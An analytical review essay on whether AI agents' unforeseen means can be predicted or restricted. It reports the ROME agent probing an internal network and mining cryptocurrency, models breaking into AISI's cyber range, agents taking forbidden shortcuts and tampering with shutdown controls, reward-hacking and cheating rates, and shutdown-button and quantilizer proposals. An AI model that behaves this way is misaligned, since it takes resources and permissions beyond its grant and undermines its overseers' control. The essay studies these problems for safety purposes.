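Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with the training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent, ROME, was using tools and running code. According to the logs, ROME had started the actions that led to the traffic. The team concluded that ROME had tried to probe the internal network. It had also opened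 a connection that could give an outside computer access to the system, and had used processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that are rewarded with new coins.

The team called these actions "instrumental side effects", a phrase that combines two different explanations, since an instrumental action serves a goal and a side effect need not. The mining would be a striking example of instrumental convergence in an ordinary training run if ROME did it to gain resources for its task, but it tells us little about convergence if it had no purpose.

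The team's account does not show that mining served the task. The team wrote that these actions were neither requested in the tasks nor required for them. Unnecessary actions can still help, but it is hard to see how mining could have. Coins don't make a program pass its tests, and the team says that mining took computing power away from training. In describing the incident, the team doesn't quote any of the agent's reasoning, compare scores with and without mining, or say whether ROME could have spent the coins.

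The irregular timing is weak evidence against the instrumental explanation. If mining had raised ROME's scores, reinforcement learning should have made it more common as training went on, but the team saw no clear pattern over time in the violations.

Press reports made the agent seem more purposeful than the team's account did. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* said that ROME "went rogue" and started a side hustle. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rejected the idea that ROME had consciously decided to mine, but described mining as a way to achieve a high score in pursuit of its objective. Nothing in the team's account of the incident supports that description. Mining uses up computing power to earn money, so it would make sense as a way to get more computing power for the task only if ROME planned to buy more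 with the proceeds, and the team describes no such plan.

At least two explanations don't involve a subgoal. One is that ROME tried mining as one of the varied actions that reinforcement learning encourages, perhaps drawing on text about mining in its training data. Live Science considered it possible that the data had covered mining, but called the trigger unclear. The other is that ROME ran somebody else's mining software without aiming to mine. The team built tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and public code sometimes contains hidden malware. An agent that installed or tested such code would also have "started" the actions that led to the traffic. The team's account of the incident doesn't rule this out.

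The full logs might settle the matter by showing whether ROME wrote the mining commands itself, what reasoning came before them and who controlled the account that received any coins. The team could also run the same saved version of the agent on the same tasks many times, blocking mining in half of the runs. If blocking it lowered the scores, mining had somehow helped with the task. If the scores stayed the same, it probably hadn't, although the agent might still have been pursuing some other goal. Testing the model as it was before reinforcement learning would show whether that stage of training had produced the behaviour.

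Whatever the explanation, the mining could have been foreseen. Criminals who break into cloud servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, and the firewall could recognise the traffic because it resembled known mining activity. ROME was not smarter than its makers, so Vinge's Principle doesn't explain the surprise. The finished model solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 24.7% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of working through typed commands. ROME is closer to Yudkowsky's case of a less competent agent that searches where people aren't looking.

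### A network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. AISI has described its ranges as sequences of weaknesses that experts arrange in advance, so the designers have a list of steps that lead to success.

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's stated aim was to test whether models can find a way into a network where nobody has intentionally planted one (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months preparing the range. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security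 Centre reviewed the design.

AISI told the models to take control of the company's research systems and gave them no other guidance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's record doesn't prove that it will always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time.

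*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack might be. The models' safeguards against misuse were off. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to intrusions, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so they could reach protected inner systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

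AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the models found routes AISI had not deliberately put there. Any successful route was bound to be unplanned, because reviewers usually fix the weaknesses they find, and those that remain are mostly ones they missed or judged unimportant. The more informative result is that two models found such a route every time, while an older one never did.

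Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of agents choosing subproblems that nobody had listed for them. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools they needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

But breaking in was the assigned task, and all of this work belonged to computer security. The narrow view allows for new means within a task's own domain, so the result doesn't count against it. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is more troubling for the narrow view. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), a system trained to look for security flaws hacked another company on its own.

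AISI was also wrong about the outcome. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Like the visitor on the way to the airport, AISI knew the goal, but it had underestimated the models' ability.

Someone checking the network's configuration could have found the setup error and foreseen that part of the models' advantage. Running the test again without the error would show whether the models had needed it. It is harder to judge whether anyone could have foreseen the techniques the models devised. AISI described the models' work in a technical report, so its staff understood it better than the 11th-century observers could understand a sketch of an air conditioner. But understanding those techniques afterwards is much easier than thinking of them beforehand.

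### Testing whether people could have known

All four cases are hard to judge in hindsight, because a means often looks obvious once someone has used it. To find out what people can foresee, researchers would have to record people's guesses before the agent starts. They could give specialists the agent's goal, its tools and a full description of its surroundings, and ask them to list every means they can think of. The agent would then run without access to the lists.

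The answer would depend on how exact a guess has to be. In the chess study, a specialist who wrote "interferes with the game files" would have predicted the category but not the particular means, which was changing the stored position of the pieces. Predicting the category may be enough for someone deciding which files to protect, but the open-ended view is mainly about particular means.

Two teams working separately could also estimate how many means both had missed. Suppose one team lists 20 means, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. If the teams work independently and every means is equally easy to think of, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five that people could have thought of are missing from both lists. In practice, both teams will tend to think of the obvious means first, which makes the overlap too large and the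 estimate too low.

If an agent used a means that neither team had listed, the researchers could give new specialists more time and see whether any found it. If they did, the first teams had just overlooked it. If large, well-informed groups stopped finding new means while agents kept using others, that would be good evidence that people currently can't foresee some means. The evidence would be stronger if the specialists watched the agent's steps and couldn't work out what they were for.

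## Can unexpected means be forecast from tests?

People may be able to forecast how often an agent will do something it shouldn't, even if nobody can foresee what it will do in a particular run. Fire insurers can estimate the number of claims next year well enough to set their prices, without knowing which houses will burn. They can do this because they insure many similar houses, and because next year's fires will mostly start in the same ways as last year's. Developers can get plenty of similar cases by running an agent on the same task many times. But they can be less sure that next year's failures will resemble this year's, because the models and the jobs people give them keep changing.

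### Office tasks with a tempting shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often agents take a useful shortcut, usually one that breaks the rules. Its seven tasks are the kind a company might give to a remote assistant, and each has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running when its team is short of credits. It can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the agent can submit a job under a privileged account that isn't its own, override a maintenance lock, or tamper with the controls that are about to shut down its machine. The prompts never mentioned the shortcuts, but the agents could find them in their files and tools.

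Each task came in eight versions, and ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program scored each run by checking what had changed in the environment, so the score didn't depend on the agent's own account. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Most of the counts below are calculated from percentage-point differences reported in the paper.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
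|---|---|
| Baseline: the rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works | 4 |
| Baseline, but with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, but with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes plus an "existential" framing | 3 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| The rules forbid the shortcut and the official route is blocked | 37 |

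Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. This fits Simon's suggestion that search widens when good options are scarce. The best evidence about why models took the shortcut comes from the two versions that permitted it. Both gave the same permission, but the count fell from 17 to 1 when the shortcut no longer helped with the task.

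The overall rate of 5.1% is a poor forecast for any particular workplace, because it averages over very different situations, including 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, the models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%. These figures imply a rate of about 3.6% for a company whose official route fails in one job in ten, and about 9.8% if it fails in half.

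The shortcuts also came mostly from a few models and tasks. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none, but each had only 168 runs. A model that takes shortcuts in 1.8% of runs would still take none in 168 runs about 5% of the time.

In one blocked version of the credits task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 tried the official steps and were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1's shortcut was typical. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had AI models review the records, and the models confirmed 83 of the 86 shortcuts. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the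 rules before it broke them or used the shortcut. A manager who knew that the official route was blocked could have guessed much of this behaviour.

Small changes to the instructions can greatly affect how often a model takes the shortcut. In a follow-up on three blocked tasks, the two Gemini models took it in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes cut this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent to report obstacles, stating the specific rule in the prompt, and giving the agent an official way to report that it was stuck. Models might also take the shortcut less often when they suspect they are being tested. The researchers found only 11 runs in which a model clearly wrote that it might be in a test, but they can't count those in which a model suspected it without writing it down.

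### Weighing a goal against a harm

A forecast would be more useful if it could predict which situations lead to harm. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied conflicts in which a model can achieve its goal only by doing something harmful. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, with stakes ranging from short delays to 100 deaths. They tested only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 2024.

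They first asked the model to compare goals with goals and harms with harms. From its answers they gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. Then they presented the conflicts and measured how strongly the model favoured the harmful answer. This measure, the margin *d*, corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), so a margin of 0 means 50%. They predicted it with a simple sum:

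*d* ≈ α + β₁ × importance − β₂ × severity

The sum explained 56% of the variation among conflicts not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. This is a good result for such a simple rule, since the scores came from questions that never set a goal against a harm.

The model's choices also predicted its actions when the two came close together. It made the harmful tool call about 98% of the time after choosing the harmful answer, and about 3% of the time after choosing to refuse.

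The probabilities changed a great deal, however, when Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. The new margin was roughly −7.53 + 1.10 × *d*. A conflict with a margin of 5 in the bare version (a 99% chance of the harmful answer) would have a margin of about −2 in the scenario (a 12% chance). The ranking of the conflicts changed less, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two versions. So a quick test like this could help developers decide which conflicts to examine first, but it would be a bad way to estimate how often harm will occur.

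The model also chose harm more often when it had to issue a tool call (74%) than when it described its next action in a sentence (48%). In a simulated mailbox, it chose harm 45% of the time when the prompt spelled out the conflict, 25% when it had to work out which action would save its goal, and 3% when it also had to find the facts in its messages.

In 84% of those runs the model neither did the harm nor refused to, mostly because it never got as far as a decision. Of the runs that did reach one, roughly one in six ended in harm. A more capable model with the same preferences would probably find the facts more often, and its rate of harm could then be much higher, so treating the 3% as a sign of restraint would lead to a bad forecast.

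### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The widest recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched in December 2026. It gives cheating rates for 20 models. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

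OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%, so you can't predict a model's cheating rate well from who made it.

A very low average can hide a serious problem with one kind of job. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes the rates more trustworthy, but outsiders have a harder time judging whether the scenarios resemble their own work.

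People want to use such rates to predict behaviour in more serious settings. Cawley (2026) claims in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about cases where the stakes are higher. *Instrumental Choices* gives this some support, since it found that critical stakes made no difference. But those stakes were only described in a prompt, and the tasks were harmless.

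There is better evidence that a rate measured in one test may not hold in another. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. Yet the same model is one of the two that never took a shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*. Both figures may be right, since the tests offered different temptations.

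Rates for single agents may not hold for teams either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect lasted into a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record of their teammates' work.

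All these rates also depend on someone noticing the cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model. Detection is difficult in long runs. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test in which models had to find the cheating commands in 169 records of AI agents doing research. The records averaged 264 commands, typically with only one cheat. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. If it had as many false alarms as misses, it missed about a third of the cheats.

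### Extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment

A test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss a behaviour that happens once in 100,000, but a widely used model may answer billions of prompts a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) devised a way to forecast such behaviours before anyone has seen them. For each prompt in the test, they estimate the probability that the model's answer will show the behaviour, which can be one in 10,000 even if the behaviour didn't appear when they tried the prompt. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

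To do this, they convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. The statistics of extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that one prompt in *n* reaches, then log(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, and so:

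*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

The corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−*Q*(*n*))).

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points has *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −19.52, using natural logarithms. For 100,000 prompts, this gives *Q* ≈ −1.41 and a probability of about one in 60. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold in this example, the logarithm of the probability is multiplied by two-thirds, so the probability goes from 10^−6 to 10^−4, then to about 10^−2.67 and 10^−1.78. A developer who had seen nothing worse than one in 10,000 in testing could therefore expect a far more dangerous prompt to turn up in use.

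Many tiny probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but a forecast of one in 60 would meet this standard if the true value were anywhere from one in 6 to one in 600.

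They also tried to forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using multiple-choice questions and many different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. An agent's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does without a list of options.

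The method assumes that the prompts people use later are like those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when they differ, which could matter a lot. In the example from Jaipersaud and Creager's study, adding a fictional scenario cut the odds of a harmful answer more than a thousandfold, and removing one could raise them as much. Developers must also specify the behaviour they are looking for in advance, so the method can forecast rare examples of a familiar problem but can't reveal one that nobody has defined.

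### Noise and clever search

An agent can be hard to predict because its behaviour is noisy or because it is good at finding solutions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate random failures from consistent ones by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour differs from one attempt to the next. Suppose two agents should each spend £100 on an order. One always spends £120, while the other spends £80 half the time and £120 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 400, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. After a few orders, an observer can predict exactly what the first agent will spend, but can learn only the odds of each amount for the second.

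Averaging four amounts that the second agent proposes independently reduces its expected error from 400 to 100. Averaging doesn't help the first agent, which has to learn the right amount.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it by giving models the same science questions, coding problems and safety questions at least 30 times. This share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. Even on a single question, a model's longer attempts were less consistent than its shorter ones. In one family of models, the larger ones failed more consistently on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Averaging one model's answers reduced its variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change its bias, as in the example of the orders.

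They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look like industrial accidents, with no stable goal behind them. ROME's cryptocurrency mining, which came and went without a clear pattern, might be such a failure. On this account, many surprises would come from agents becoming incoherent, and it would be a mistake to look for an unfamiliar plan behind them.

But the tasks had clear right answers, so they left little room for the surprises that worry defenders of the open-ended view. An agent that finds a way to cheat may use it on every attempt, and if it passes all of a program's tests that way, the measure for the coding tasks would record no error. Hägele and colleagues say their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between what the trainers rewarded and what the trainers wanted, and they worry that where there is such a mismatch, bias would come to dominate as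 models improve.

Averaging or voting won't stop an agent that searches cleverly for the wrong thing, because several copies of it may all find the same exploit. If the agent has learned to collect useless keys, for example, its copies would vote to collect them too. Developers would have to change what the agent is aiming for or remove the opportunity. However, one run in a realistic test may be enough to reveal a consistent exploit, whereas measuring the rate of a rare accident can take thousands of runs. Averaging also has limited use for noisy agents that act in the world, since there is no way to average actions such as deleting files.

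### When a new kind of act appears

A rate covers only the acts that the test registers. Two runs in *Instrumental Choices* show how easily a test can miss one. In both, the official route was blocked and Kimi K2.6 found an unusual way round the obstacle. In one run it changed a setting so that the route no longer counted as blocked. In the other it stopped a background program, which made the official tool fall back on another way of working. The automatic scorer marked both runs as invalid, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues added them to the count of 86 by hand.

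New abilities make this problem worse. More testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, which never took control of AISI's simulated company network, would not have forecast GPT-6 Astra's success there. Forbidden behaviour can also become more frequent from one model to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in the same simulations. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services the target relies on.) AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to block such activity, so these results show what the model attempts without them.

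Researchers can look for new kinds of failure directly instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the forecasters, built a program called AutoElicit. It starts with an ordinary computer task and a harm that might plausibly occur, then repeatedly rewords the instructions, keeping them realistic and innocent, to try to make an agent cause that harm. It succeeded with up to 72.5% of its starting cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku. This is not the rate that users would see, because the program searches for instructions that lead to harm. The search gives developers a list of failures whose rates they could then measure.

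Another approach is to test whether a warning about one exploit prevents others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants cheats in coding tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. The prompts give agents different amounts of information about the cheat, and some don't anticipate it. This is closer to the problem developers face, although the researchers still know about every cheat they planted.

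To find out whether tests can forecast unexpected means, developers would have to publish forecasts before releasing a model. They could list the kinds of forbidden act they expect, with a rate for each and a combined rate for all others. After some months of use, independent reviewers could compare the forecasts with what happened. Accurate rates for the listed acts would show that the developers understood the familiar risks. The frequency of unlisted acts would matter more for judging the open-ended view.

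Reviewers could also estimate the chance that the next incident will involve a new kind of act, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. They would divide the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 12 kinds have appeared only once in 200 incidents, the chance is about 6%. The estimate assumes that the model and its work stay the same, so reviewers would have to repeat it for each new model. Developers would have good reason to rely on their lists of known kinds of act if the figure stayed low from one model to the next, but accurate rates for those kinds would offer much less protection if it jumped whenever models gained a new ability.

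The reviewers would need to read a random sample of ordinary runs in full, including runs that raised no alarm. If they relied on a tool that detects only known kinds of cheating, they would find few new kinds even if many existed.

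## Can the choice of subproblems be restricted in advance?

Reviewers can count new kinds of forbidden act only after agents have committed them. Developers would rather rule out harmful subproblems beforehand. The simplest way is to prohibit each one as they think of or encounter it, but this works badly if the agent can find a close substitute for a prohibited subproblem.

### Prohibitions and their neighbours

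Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* names the problem after the substitute, the option most like the forbidden one among those the prohibition doesn't cover. Its example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. When the developers subtract 100 points from its score for giving people heroin, it turns to cocaine. They then penalise every drug on the list of illegal drugs, and it starts planning research into a new one.

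The developers then manage to define and penalise forcing any mind-altering drug on people. The AI plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. The developers penalise that too, and the AI goes back to the rubbish and all seems well. Later it becomes capable enough to stop the developers editing it, and it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

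The penalties achieve little because the AI can switch to another option that scores almost as well. Suppose heroin scores 90 on the AI's measure of happiness, cocaine 89 and jokes 10. A penalty of 100 takes heroin down to −10, but the AI can switch to cocaine and lose only one point. To get it back to telling jokes, the developers have to penalise every option that scores more than 10, including the ones nobody has thought of. The AI may also behave well for a while after each penalty only because it hasn't yet discovered the next option, so good behaviour after a fix is weak evidence that the fix will last.

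According to Arbital, the problem arises under three conditions:

1. The agent searches for whatever satisfies its goal, so an option similar to the blocked one will probably satisfy it too.
2. The domain is rich, so people can't be sure they have described all the similar options. In tic-tac-toe they can. Someone who forbids the centre square can check that no other square does the same job.
3. The agent has no complete definition of what people value in the domain. Chess programs don't need endless fixes of this kind, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

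In a comment, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, accepted the argument but doubted that it would matter much. He thought that a system built to maximise something "but rule out some bad solutions" was so clearly doomed that reasonable people wouldn't build it. He favoured agents that choose actions their overseers would approve of. The article's author replied that such agents would probably also turn out to maximise something over a rich domain once somebody worked out the design in detail.

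People behave this way too. When a government bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to one that barely complies with the new law. In the office tasks described earlier, Kimi K2.6 similarly changed a setting so that a blocked route no longer counted as blocked.

An older case is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, offered it as a real example. Changing the game's rules acted as a prohibition, and according to this reader, Eurisko found a nearby strategy several times. This is good evidence that a search can adapt to new rules, but weaker evidence of danger, because a wargame defines winning and there is nothing wrong with finding another legal way to win.

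Armstrong's post proposes that agents learn the purpose of a prohibition. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. When its owners forbid it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, then a red one. It would do better to work out what the prohibitions have in common. Armstrong hoped that an agent given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people might even infer that it shouldn't imprison small children.

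One commenter found this plausible because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the intended rule isn't always the simpler one. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be simpler than "do what people want". Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

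A third reader objected that the vase example was unrealistic. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break the blue ones. Current language models are probably more like the child than Armstrong's robot, since they have learned from a lot of text about what people mean by their instructions. But an agent can understand the purpose of a rule and still exploit a gap in it, as people do with tax law.

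### Removing a single subgoal

Developers know that an agent may try to avoid being switched off, so they might hope to remove at least that subgoal. Soares uses the example of a broom that fills a cauldron to explain why this is hard. He wants a suspend button that lets Mickey switch the broom from working to being suspended. The broom should have no incentive to control whether Mickey does this, but it should have an incentive not to break the button by accident.

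Suppose Mickey gives the broom one point for a full cauldron when the button is off, and one point for being suspended when the button is on. If the broom has a 90% chance of filling the cauldron and a 99% chance of suspending itself, it gains 0.09 points on average by getting Mickey to press the button, which it could do by frightening him. If suspending itself were harder than filling the cauldron, it would gain by stopping him from pressing the button. The broom might also exploit a loophole in the definition of suspension by building a second machine to fill the cauldron and then switching itself off.

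The obvious repair is to adjust the scores so that the broom always expects the same number of points whether the button is on or off. In this example, Mickey would subtract 0.09 points whenever the button was on. This removes the broom's reason to influence him, but gives it no reason to keep the button working. Soares points out that the adjusted broom acts as if nobody would ever press the button. It would accept a software update that deleted the button's code as unused, or build helpers that ignored the button.

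In 2017 he knew of no method that met all three conditions. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, discuss a different approach, where the system is unsure what its goal should be and believes that its operators know. Such a system has good reason to let them correct it, but the old incentives return as soon as it becomes confident in a wrong goal.

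All this effort concerns one subgoal that everybody expected. Developers can't adjust the score for a subgoal they haven't thought of, so they need restrictions that exclude subgoals without naming them.

### Lists of what is permitted

Arbital concludes that developers should specify what an agent may do, instead of removing bad options from everything it could do. A literal list of permitted options would be too short to be useful, so the agent has to extend it a little. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) calls for concepts that are both simple and narrow. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. Both "odd numbers" and "odd numbers between 3 and 19" fit, but the second admits far fewer new cases. An agent that learned a narrow concept from 20 burritos would make one very like them. With a broader concept,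 it might make something poisonous that looked like a burrito.

The same idea applies to plans. An agent with a narrow concept of how people make burritos would cook one, even if it could assemble one from molecules. It could ask the user before taking any step unlike the examples it learned from.

It is hard to make the concept narrow enough without making it too narrow. Taylor and colleagues imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If the system's concept of a screwdriver is too broad, it may produce extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheap to make. If the concept covers only the 10,000 screwdrivers it was shown, the system can't make any, because it can't copy one exactly. Picking the object that a trained classifier scores as most certain to be a screwdriver doesn't help, since such objects are often bizarre cases that the classifier gets wrong.

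Permitted steps can also add up to a harmful plan. In the tournament room, a list might allow White to send emails, ask staff questions and log in with a valid password, which is all it needs to access the camera footage. An agent with 50 permitted steps can arrange them into about 10^17 ten-step plans, too many for anyone to check. A list of permitted plans would avoid this but would exclude nearly everything new.

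Restricting an agent's subproblems in advance is therefore a large disadvantage when the job needs a new method. An agent limited to a list of known attacks, for example, might never have broken into AISI's hardened network. Christiano commented that a conservative agent would be at a significant disadvantage to one that wasn't. For routine work, where the known methods are good enough, the disadvantage may be small.

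### Choosing at random from the better options

Developers could instead limit how hard the agent searches. A target such as a 99% chance of success would stop the broom from fetching more water, but it only removes the incentive to improve a plan that already meets the target. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the target.

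Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer to deal with this, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports. It needs a trusted distribution, which gives a probability to each available action. This could be the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer then works in three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve the goal.
2. It keeps the best ones, going down the ranking until they make up a fraction *q* of the total probability.
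3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

With *q* = 1, the quantilizer just imitates people. As *q* approaches 0, it picks the best action that a person might conceivably take. In between, Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a limit on how far it can depart from the trusted distribution. If *D*(*a*) is the probability of an action under that distribution and *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then:

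*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Suppose a person doing the job would cause a disaster one time in a million, and *q* is 0.01. In the worst case, every disastrous action is among the top 1%. The quantilizer picks only from that 1%, so it would cause a disaster 100 times as often as the person, or one time in 10,000. For the same reason, its expected harm is at most 100 times the person's. This bound is useful because it holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

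The random choice is essential because an agent that gives each action a bonus for being humanlike, and then takes the action with the highest total score, may settle on a single action. If that action is harmful, the agent will take it every time.

The bound becomes much weaker when an agent makes many choices. If it makes 1,000 separate choices with the same odds as before, people would cause a disaster in about 0.1% of cases, while the quantilizer could cause one in up to about 10%. Plans with several steps weaken the bound further, because the factor of 1/*q* applies at each step and can grow to (1/*q*)^*n* over *n* steps. Suppose a disaster takes three particular steps in a row, and a person would take each with a probability of one in 1,000. People would take all three once in a billion attempts. The quantilizer might take each step with a probability of one in ten, and so take all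 three once in 1,000 attempts, a million times as often.

A developer can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a whole plan at once, which keeps the factor at 1/*q*. But that requires a trusted distribution over whole plans, and the agent can do only about as well as the best 1% of plans people would produce. Suppose only one human plan in a billion would work for a task. The quantilizer would need a *q* of about one in a billion to be likely to succeed, and a bound of a billion times the human risk offers no useful protection. This is a serious problem for using quantilizers on tasks like Bensinger's example of whole-brain emulation.

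In the post *when to use quantilization*, Carey explains that the guarantee covers actions with hidden costs but not ones with large hidden benefits. If people's actions occasionally do great harm and occasionally do great good that the score doesn't measure, and the two balance out, a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. When the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Carey thinks this may well describe a fully general, autonomous task, because its consequences can spread so widely.

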